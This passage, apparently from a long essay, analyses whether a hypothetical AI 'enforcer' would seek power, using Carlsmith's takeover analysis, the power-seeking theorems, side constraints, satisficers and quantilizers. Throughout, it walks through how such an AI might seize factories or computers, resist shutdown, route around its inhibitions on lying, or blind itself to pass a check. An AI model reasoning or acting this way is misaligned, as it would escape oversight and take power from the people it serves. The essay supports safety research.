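Carlsmith replies for the other side that great power removes most of these obstacles. If an AI can take over easily and in many different ways, it doesn't need to worry about failing. In the calculation, if a failed seizure loses only 0.1 points and a successful one gains 0.1, the enforcer should go ahead if its chance of success is above 50%. Carlsmith isn't sure the first superintelligence would have such a large advantage, because other capable AIs would probably exist by then, and he thinks people should try not to give one system that position. But an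 enforcer's builders might give it that position on purpose, as Neyman's plan for the night watchman would.

The remaining factor is what Carlsmith calls inhibitions, an AI's aversion to the things it would have to do to gain power, such as lying or breaking into computers. Let i be the strength of this aversion on the same scale as g. If i is larger than g, the enforcer won't seize the factories even if it is certain to succeed. Since an effective enforcer has so little left to gain, a fairly weak aversion would be enough to stop it. This is probably the sceptics' best argument, and it works even for a dominant enforcer, as long as the aversion applies to every route to the power in question.

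Carlsmith expects a very powerful AI to look for actions that its inhibitions don't cover, perhaps deceiving people in some way that doesn't match its internal definition of lying. But he thinks this problem may be manageable if designers have good control over the inhibitions. They could then forbid lying, manipulation, hacking, takeover itself, and anything the overseers wouldn't approve of on the spot.

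### Preventing violations and not committing them

Moral philosophers have long distinguished an aversion to doing something from a goal of preventing it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that popularised the night-watchman state, Nozick contrasts two ways of taking rights seriously. On the first, respect for rights is a goal, and people should minimise the total number of violations, whoever commits them. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. An introduction to his work by Essential Scholars (2022) describes them as boundary conditions on how people may treat one another.

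Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference between a goal and a side constraint with a sheriff who can stop a riot that would kill ten innocent people, but only by executing one innocent person. If his goal is to minimize innocent deaths, he should execute that person. Under a side constraint against killing he may not, although he would be free to save the ten in some other way. The Pomona notes explain that the constraint forbids him to kill but does not require him to prevent others from killing.

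The same prohibition can therefore produce very different AIs. If "no engineered pandemics" is only a side constraint on an AI's own conduct, the AI makes no viruses but doesn't stop anyone else from making them, so it isn't an enforcer. If the prohibition is only a goal, the AI is the maximizer described in the previous section. A restrained enforcer would need both a goal of preventing engineered pandemics and side constraints on how it pursues that goal.

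Suppose an enforcer learns that somebody in a district of 1,000 homes is making a dangerous virus, but not who. The maximizer searches every home that night and leaves sensors behind in case anyone there tries again. The distress of the 999 innocent households doesn't affect its score. The restrained enforcer also has the goal of preventing an outbreak, but it may not enter a home without evidence against someone who lives there. It can check the sales records that laboratory suppliers send it, talk to anyone willing to help, warn hospitals and start work on a vaccine. If it still has no suspect, it stays out of all 1,000 homes, even if it expects people to die as a result. A violator who works alone, buys nothing unusual and tells nobody will probably succeed.

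The constraint must also limit the enforcer's own actions rather than give it a second goal. If the enforcer had the goal of keeping people unwatched, it would have a reason to stop everyone else from watching them, perhaps by breaking into companies and police stations to destroy their cameras. A side constraint against watching people in their homes applies only to the enforcer's own cameras, so the enforcer can comply by not installing any.

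But the enforcer might then pay a private firm to search the homes, or persuade a parliament to order the search. The builders would want the constraint to cover what the enforcer gets others to do. If they extended it to everything others do that the enforcer could have prevented, it would become a goal again. So they would have to distinguish causing a search from merely allowing one, and philosophers still argue about that distinction. Constraints of this kind protect people, so they would not rule out the computer on an asteroid either.

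Builders would also have to decide whether a constraint can ever have exceptions. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter in a collection on Nozick's book, objects that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can believe that rights usually limit what people may do for a good cause without believing that they always do. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when breaking one would avert a moral catastrophe. Many people would want an exception for that, and an ordinary sheriff would almost never need it. But everything on an enforcer's list is a catastrophe, so the exception would cover most of its work, and even the restrained enforcer would search the 1,000 homes.

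## What the power-seeking theorems prove about an enforcer

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents would seek power under many different goals. The critics discussed here mostly accept the mathematics but question what it implies about real AI systems. An enforcer is an unusual case because its builders would choose its goal, whereas most of the theorems are about agents whose goals nobody knows.

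### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model, in which the universe is divided into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores each region by its final state and picks the strategy with the highest total, so it is a maximizer.

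The central theorem is about a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. Suppose the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss, as with solar panels that eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose also that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. Suppose one of these regions contains four 0s, and a neighbouring region that doesn't count towards the goal also has four bits. If the agent leaves the neighbouring region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other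 two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four neighbouring bits, it gets enough energy to flip all four 0s to 1s.

Even if the agent cared about the neighbouring region, it would set bits there to 1, or burn them for use elsewhere, until at most one 0 was left. In the general model, the agent still takes resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

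So an enforcer's builders could not protect a city just by giving the enforcer some concern for it. Suppose the enforcer cares whether the city keeps control of its own computers, but this can never matter more than 0.001 on a scale where a violation costs 1. If taking the computers would cut the chance of a violation by 0.002, the enforcer takes them. (The model itself leaves out chance, so this example treats a lower chance of violation as a higher score.)

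Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising, since an agent will readily destroy things it cares little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. The model doesn't show that an AI would care as little about people, since its designers choose how much each region counts and could give a large weight to the one where people live. He also suggests simple remedies, such as capping the agent's score or reducing the score of any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

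His objection is a good reply to the claim that AI systems in general would strip the Earth. But a pure enforcer gives no weight to anything outside its list of prohibitions. An upper bound on its score wouldn't help by itself either, because the score already has one, which it reaches when there are no violations. The penalty for catastrophic acts might help, though it would give the enforcer a concern besides its prohibitions.

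The theorem doesn't determine how much the agent takes. If its own region in the toy universe had only a single 0, it would burn one bit in a neighboring region to flip that 0. It would then have no reason either to burn the other bits or to spare them. How much an enforcer takes therefore depends on whether it ever runs out of uses for resources. In the earlier model it never did, because each extra unit halved the risk but never removed it.

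Plentiful resources elsewhere don't guarantee that an agent would spare the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that an agent might find it easier to run computers and solar panels in the asteroid belt, but that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that it would use more resources in taking the Earth's than it would gain. They doubt that it would, since every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. For the same reason, they expect a powerful agent to trade with people only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

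### More options under most goals

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, discounting later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it at a state *s* by

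POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward at *s*, V\*(*s*, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already at *s* and cannot change that. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

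In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has an entrance and two further spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one spot and must return there immediately after visiting the other. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

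Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets one state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can choose the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. The average for the left-hand room is in between, at about 0.59 if γ is 0.9.

These figures depend on the random rewards, but the theorem relies only on a symmetry. The agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one, and a little more. So if a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right the better choice. Turner and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

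Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about shutdown for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Shutdown is just one of the places where such an agent could end up, so most reward functions favour another. They conclude that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care a great deal about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

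"Most" is weaker here than it sounds, because the count ignores ties. In the example, a long-run agent could like seven of the eight states equally and dislike only one. Shuffling which state it dislikes gives eight possible agents. The one that dislikes shutdown will avoid shutting down. The other seven lose nothing by shutting down, so they have no reason to resist. The theorem still holds, because one shuffle favours staying on and none favours shutting down.

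Nearly every outcome also satisfies an enforcer, so whether it would resist shutdown depends on what happens afterward. In the model, nothing happens after shutdown, so no violation can follow. In reality, a violation would become more likely once it was off, which makes the enforcer like the one agent in eight that does resist shutdown.

Seeking more power isn't always optimal, even for agents with random goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to three final states, or take a shorter route that leads to only two of them. With random rewards, the junction has a power of 3/4 and the shorter route 2/3, yet the shorter route is optimal two-thirds of the time. Similarly, building up general capacity first might only delay an enforcer in stopping a violator it already knew about.

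The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally and can fully observe its world. Turner and colleagues say that it does not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later relaxed the assumption of optimal action and found similar tendencies in a range of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that designers can redirect towards different outcomes. They speculate that this will apply to advanced AI systems that learn from rewards, but Thorstad replies that such a claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. Turner told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed to him an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a powerful AI, partly because of the 2021 theorem.

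### Whether shuffled goals tell us anything

Thorstad thinks that counting shuffled goals is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. He imagines an agent in the two-room example that values shutdown at 3, the two spots on the left at 2 and the two on the right at 1. It will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the spots on the right, it will go right instead. Many other shuffles would also keep it running, but an agent with the original values will still shut itself down.

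The count might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled goals, for instance after slightly different training. Thorstad doubts that training is so haphazard. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of those crimes, but that doesn't mean he helps her by luck.

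Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, acknowledging that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not establish.

Thorstad's Dreamland problem challenges the counting more directly. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

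If agents really would go to Dreamland, people could easily deal with a shutdown-resistant AI by teaching it about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might see that one sheep-counting state is much like another and treat the whole of Dreamland as a kind of shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this idea. If it is right, though, the number of states would be a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state would no longer show that agents will avoid it.

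An enforcer would refuse to enter Dreamland, because somebody could build a rival superintelligence while it was counting sheep there. Which sheep it was counting would make no difference to the enforcer, so Thorstad seems right that counting states is a mistake. But the enforcer would resist ordinary shutdown for the same reason it would refuse Dreamland, unless something else could enforce the ban in its place. That reason comes from what the enforcer wants and doesn't depend on counting states.

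According to Thorstad, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) suggests that agents with random desires would tend only to keep their options open, preserve their current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a tendency to take control of humanity. Disempowering people might even close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

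This is reassuring about an agent picked at random, but less so about an enforcer, whose job is to prevent every violation of a ban. For that job, the number of options the enforcer keeps for itself matters much less than the number of ways other people still have to break the ban. A maximizing enforcer would close off a million harmless options for other people if doing so also closed off one route to a violation.

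### The kinds of power that agents would want

Gallow also warns against defining power in a way that guarantees it is useful, such as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Tarsney tries to find definitions that avoid this problem and don't depend on what the agent wants.

Tarsney describes each position an agent could reach by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. He then gives the agent a random goal, with three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He asks how likely the agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions, and gets different answers for four meanings of "more powerful".

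| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with a random goal chooses |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| All the lotteries of the other position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
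| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | More likely to choose it than the other |

A relabelled copy attaches the same probabilities to different outcomes, much like Turner's matching rooms. An improvement "in every direction" means the agent can now make whatever outcomes it wants a little more likely. Money, energy and computing power come closest to this, because they help with almost anything.

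Survival and free information fit the first row. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, and an agent with new information can always ignore it. Tarsney replies to Gallow that these results are substantive, because an agent will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach a position that is better in every respect. But he admits that such positions are rare, because almost every real choice involves giving something up.

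The result in the second row holds for every agent that maximizes its expected score and prefers some outcomes to others, even if its goal isn't random. That includes a maximizing enforcer. If a new data centre let the enforcer make any outcome it chose more likely, the enforcer could use it to make "no violation" more likely, so it would take the data centre. It would have no such reason if it could already rule out a violation with certainty, but real enforcers probably never could. The result can also fail when gaining power has drawbacks. If seizing the data centre turned governments against the enforcer, it would lose the outcomes it could reach only with their help, so the seizure would no longer let it make any outcome it chose more likely.

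Tarsney proves that no single scale of power that ranks any two positions can predict what agents with random goals are likely to choose. His counterexample has ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine with a chance of 1/9 each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves the other nine with a chance of 1/12 each.

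An agent that dislikes only one outcome scores 0 for that outcome and 1 for any other. If it can rule out the bad outcome, it is certain to score 1. If it can only promote a good one, the bad one still has a 1/12 chance, so its expected score is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome, and scores 0 for the rest, would rather promote that outcome than rule out another. Ruling out another leaves it with a 1/9 chance of getting what it wants, while promoting the one it wants raises that chance to 3/12.

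| Agent | Expected score if it can rule out one outcome | Expected score if it can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 0.917 |
| Wants a single outcome | 0.111 | 0.25 |

If we know only that an agent has some goal, we can't tell which of the two positions it would choose, and it makes little sense to call either more powerful. This problem disappears for an agent that could have absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would let it both rule out and promote outcomes, so no position could be better, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, which is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for dominant agents.

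### When the goal is known

None of these papers discusses enforcers, and their models use random goals to represent our ignorance of what an AI wants. People would know what goal they had meant to give an enforcer, so most of the counting is unnecessary and we can ask directly which kinds of power the enforcer would find useful. If training accidentally gave it some other goal, people would not know what it wanted, and theorems about unknown goals would apply to it again.

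The enforcer closely resembles the agent that is content with all outcomes but one. It doesn't mind whether people cure cancer or colonise Mars, as long as nobody breaks the ban. So it would value the power to block things far more than the power to bring them about. Surveillance, sabotage and control of the chip factories would be more useful to it than the ability to design new medicines, except where medicines help to stop an engineered pandemic.

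Blocking power is also the kind that takes the most from other people. Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggest, then each has absolute power over the toppings. But an enforcer can rule out a rival superintelligence only if nobody else can build one. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, but an enforcer's task includes at least some disempowering of others.

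On the other hand, an agent that is easily pleased has less to gain from a gamble, as in the earlier example of the chip factories. Suppose a bid for absolute power scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent that wants a single outcome, and can only rule one out, expects to score 0.111 without a bid, so a 12 percent chance of success is enough to make a bid worthwhile. An enforcer that already has a 99 percent chance of preventing any violation would need a better than 99 percent chance of success. Tarsney likewise says that absolute power will not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good, or one that would have to give up a lot in the attempt.

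As Carlsmith's reply implied, this caution fades if the enforcer is already dominant, like Neyman's night watchman. The enforcer might then be a few safe steps from near-absolute power, and even a very small improvement on 99 percent would be worth taking.

Tarsney sets aside agents that are averse to power-seeking itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general tendency to seek power might remain. The builders of an enforcer are better off than someone facing an unknown AI, because they can try to build in the aversion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think designers can avoid the danger in their model either by not building powerful maximizers or by giving the AI a goal that makes it treat the places where people live as people would want. The second approach is harder when the list of prohibitions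 is shorter, because a short list leaves out almost everything people want from those places.

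## Limiting how hard the enforcer optimizes

The argument that an enforcer would expand its power is strongest for a maximizer, so some researchers would keep the goal but change how the system chooses. Mild optimization is any design that makes an agent stop short of the highest-scoring option. Its proponents argue that the pressure to expand comes from searching for the best plan, so an agent that settles for less should produce fewer extreme plans. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe part of the wider aim as avoiding undesirable behaviour even when the objective does not fully match what the operators intended. An enforcer is a natural candidate for mild optimization because its goal leaves out nearly everything people want.

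### Settling for good enough

The simplest mild optimizer is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold. Suppose the builders tell an enforcer to keep the yearly chance of a violation at or below 1 percent. In the earlier model, where each extra unit of resources halves the risk, 3.3 units are enough, but 13 or 100 units would also pass. The threshold rules out plans that are too weak but not plans that are stronger than necessary. If the enforcer picked a whole number of units from 4 to 100 at random, it would hold 52 on average, and it would take more than ten units 93 percent of the time.

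The threshold has to apply to the probability of success, because a cap on the score does not restrain a maximizer. Designers sometimes try to limit how hard an AI optimizes by capping its score, so that a paperclip maker gets no credit beyond its ninth paperclip, but an enforcer's score already has a cap.

The result that Turner and Tadepalli proved for agents that do not choose optimally also covers satisficers. For example, an agent might have three possible outcomes, one it can reach with its present powers and two it can reach only by gaining more. It picks at random among the outcomes that score above its threshold. If only the first outcome passes, swapping its score with that of either of the others makes the other outcome the only one that passes. So for every way of scoring the outcomes that favours keeping its present powers, at least two favour gaining more. The argument works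 for any rule that depends only on how well each option scores, including one that picks the worst option.

Counting goals in this way tells us little about an enforcer, whose goal we know. But the model leads to a similar conclusion without this counting, because there are many more ways to have too much power than to have just enough.

The outcome depends heavily on how the enforcer picks among the plans that pass. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes satisficers as taking the first action that exceeds the threshold. Such an enforcer would stop near 3.3 units if it started with the smallest plans and added powers one at a time. If it started with the plans that human generals find most natural, it might stop at a much worse one.

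An obvious repair is to have the enforcer choose the plan with the smallest footprint that meets the risk limit. In the model, it would look for the smallest r that satisfies 0.10 × 2^(−r) ≤ 0.01, and it would choose 3.3 units rather than 13. This is an improvement, but the enforcer would again search hard, this time for plans that score as small. If the measure counts computers, blackmailing fifty ministers has a smaller footprint than building a data centre. The repair therefore needs a measure that is hard to cheat, which designers of impact penalties are trying to find. It also needs a risk limit that a fixed footprint can meet, such as 1 percent a year. If the limit is 1 percent for all time, even the smallest footprint that meets it grows forever.

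### When a satisficer builds a maximizer

A satisficer might also meet its threshold by creating an AI that keeps optimizing past it. In the 2011 blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficing AI able to rewrite itself can reach its threshold extremely easily by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal can expect to score at least as well, because it always makes the best decision and a satisficer sometimes does not. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the threshold.

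A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss Sally expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too few. If she made herself a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9. Another reader pointed out that she could instead choose her whole strategy in advance and stick to it without rewriting herself, although in this game she would have to choose the same strategy as a maximizer.

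The post's argument doesn't fully support its title. If a satisficer already has a plan above the threshold, building a maximizer is just another acceptable option, and the satisficer has no more reason to choose it than to carry out the plan it has. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous, but to conclude that, we would also have to know how the agent chooses among acceptable options. Still, an enforcer could easily end up in Sally's position. If violators improved until none of the enforcer's own plans could keep the risk below 1 percent, but a stronger optimizer could, building that optimizer would be the only way for the enforcer to do its job.

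An enforcer that always chooses the plan requiring the fewest resources could still expand its power, because writing a short program that goes on to seize half the world's computers may require almost none. To prevent this, the builders would have to count whatever the program seizes as resources used by the enforcer itself.

Another possible fix is to require that the enforcer's estimate of success never fall below the threshold later on. This should discourage it from creating anything it cannot control, but a commenter on Armstrong's post noted that an agent could meet the requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because it would then never receive bad news. For example, an enforcer that was confident there were no violators would remain confident if it stopped looking for them.

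### Choosing at random from the better plans

Satisficers run into trouble because their threshold treats a strange plan and an ordinary one alike if both pass. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that also takes account of how ordinary a plan is. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of options. It works in four steps:

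1. Start with a distribution D, which gives every plan a probability. The builders must trust D enough to be willing to draw a plan from it blindly.
2. Estimate how well each plan would serve the goal, and rank the plans.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the plans kept have a total probability of q under D, and discard the rest.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

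If q is 1, the agent simply imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that D could produce.

The safety guarantee follows from the fourth step. The plans that remain had a total probability of q, and now have a total probability of 1, so the agent has divided each plan's probability by q. Every other plan drops to zero. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets less than its full share.) If Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan *a*, then

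Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / q.

Adding this up over all the plans that lead to an event shows that the event also becomes at most 1/q times as likely. Likewise, the expected value of any cost that is never negative is at most 1/q times what it is under D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of D, and a 0.01-quantilizer, where the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on costs has a higher expected score.

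The builders need to know only that harmful plans are rare in D, not what those plans look like. This is a big advantage over a list of forbidden actions, which a clever planner might find a way around. The argument about satisficers also need not apply to a quantilizer, because its choice depends on D as well as on score. Turner and Tadepalli's result still covers a quantilizer whose D gives every plan the same probability, since such a D does not favour ordinary plans over strange ones.

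Suppose 1 in 10,000 plans in an enforcer's trusted distribution involves seizing power, and q is 0.01. If all of those plans rank among the best 1 percent, which is likely if power helps with the goal, the chance that the enforcer chooses one is 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1 percent. A maximizer would always choose to seize power if that was the best plan, however rare such plans were.

A 1 percent chance of seizing power would be tolerable for a single decision, but an enforcer makes many. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

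| Fraction kept (q) | Highest chance of a seizure in one decision | Highest chance over 100 decisions | Over 100 decisions, if 1 in 1,000,000 trusted plans is a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

If the builders want to keep the chance of a seizure over 100 decisions to 1 percent, and 1 in 10,000 plans is a seizure, then q has to be 1 and the enforcer can't optimize at all. To use a q of 0.01, they need a distribution of plans in which at most one in a million is a seizure.

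The problem remains if the enforcer quantilizes only once, over complete plans for all 100 decisions. About 1 percent of those plans would contain a seizure. If the plans with a seizure all scored well, the enforcer would almost always choose one of them. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The builders could undermine the guarantee themselves. If 99 out of 100 trusted plans achieve nothing, the builders will be tempted to discard those and draw again. Seizures of power would not be discarded, so they would make up about 1 in 100 of the remaining plans, and the guarantee would no longer rule anything out.

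### Where trusted plans for policing the world would come from

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Many people have stacked boxes or driven vans, so there is plenty of ordinary behaviour to copy. But nobody has policed the whole world against a rival superintelligence. The nearest examples come from armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, which have often carried out mass surveillance and sometimes staged coups. A distribution based on their behaviour would include seizures of power far more often than once in a million plans.

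Builders could instead ask careful people to write new plans. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million of these plans involved seizing power, builders would have to examine about three million without finding one that did, and they would have to recognise every such plan they saw. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* proposes drawing many outputs from a language model that has had no reinforcement learning and choosing from the best of them, though the commenter expects the results to be too poor in practice. Such a model also learns from what people write, which includes many stories about machines that take over the world, so builders would still have to check how often it proposed a takeover.

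Taylor's quantilizer offers an answer to the worry that a mild optimizer would build a stronger one. Maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it is a good way to satisfice. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under D, the distribution of trusted plans. It may have been safe to assume in 2015 that such a handoff would be bizarre, but once officials routinely pass their hardest problems to AI systems, human plans will often include one. If 1 in 50 trusted plans hands the work to a powerful optimizer, and those plans score best, then a 0.01-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1% of plans, will choose one every time.

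The bound limits good plans as well as bad ones. If only one trusted plan in a million would uncover a well-hidden project, a 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Builders want a superintelligent enforcer largely because it could think of plans that people would not. A quantilizer can plan much better than a typical person, but it cannot rely on ideas that human planners almost never have. This trade-off seems unavoidable, because the guarantee works by limiting all rare plans, including brilliant ones.

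### When the guarantee holds, and how quantilizers have performed

The bound on harm also assumes that whatever the agent's score leaves out never improves its true performance. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the trusted plans lose k through it on average, then a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. With k at 0.002 and q at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

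Carey shows that if the hidden part can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, the quantilizer has no guarantee and only pure imitation has one. The trusted plans might look harmless on average because a few wonderful ones make up for a few terrible ones, and the ranking could discard the wonderful ones. For an enforcer, the wonderful plans might be those in which an officer disobeys an order and so prevents a massacre. *When to use quantilization* treats hidden effects as potentially unlimited in both directions for fully general, autonomous tasks, and policing the world is surely such a task.

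Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, giving each agent a misleading score. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three and did badly at the real task. The quantilizers beat them each time. Plain imitation of human players beat the quantilizers in two of the three tasks, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly won the hopping task. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results support the general idea more than the theorem.

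An enforcer's instruments may also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that receive false readings in some states. A maximizer seeks the state with the highest reading, which may well be false, while a quantilizing agent chooses at random among states with readings above a threshold. If 1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold that gives the paper's bound is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random works because most high readings are then genuine. An enforcer could not assume this about its own readings, since a hidden laboratory produces the same reading as no laboratory.

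AI developers have shown limited enthusiasm for these methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, which significantly reduces performance, and does not expect the benefits to justify the loss. *MONA* (2025) lists the difficulty of judging what counts as "good enough" as the main shortcoming of quantilization. Its own method limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, and relies on an overseer to consider the longer term when approving the agent's steps. An enforcer's builders might accept a slower or clumsier system if it had less effect on the world. Deciding what is good enough would be harder, because they would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

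### Asking for a range of results

A more recent design gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the agent an aspiration, meaning a set of acceptable results on several measures at once. In the paper's example, a shopper should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, so buying a thousand oranges would be as much a failure as buying none.

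The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find which average results it could still achieve from each state. It then chooses an action at random, with odds that keep the average result inside the acceptable set. After seeing what the action led to, it sets a new, still achievable aspiration for the rest of the task. If the original aspiration is achievable, the method guarantees that the agent fulfils it on average.

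An enforcer's aspiration could be to keep the yearly risk at or below 1 percent while holding no more than five units of resources. In the model, it could hold four units, for a risk of about 0.6 percent, and would have no reason to seek a fourteenth unit. The builders should specify a range rather than an exact figure. The simplest version in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* makes the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If the target were a 1 percent risk and the world became so peaceful that the risk fell to 0.2 percent, the enforcer would have to make violations more likely in order to meet the target.

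But the guarantee applies only to averages. An enforcer with a 90 percent chance of taking four units and a 10 percent chance of taking 14 would hold five on average, with an average risk of about 0.56 percent. It would fulfil the aspiration even though 14 units is nearly three times the intended limit. Dima and colleagues propose using the agent's remaining freedom of choice to favour more conservative actions, and discuss several criteria that they describe as heuristic. Their method also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which an enforcer searching for hidden violators can't do.

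### Theoretical results from 2026

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some mathematical support for the idea behind mild optimization. It considers an agent with a proxy goal, which carries only a limited amount of information about what people want. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than one that knows nothing about people's wishes. But if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, some proxy would improve on the present state of affairs, no matter how little information it carries. A short list of prohibitions carries very little information, so both results seem relevant to an enforcer. The second result shows only that a good combination of proxy and limits exists, though, and builders would still have to find it.

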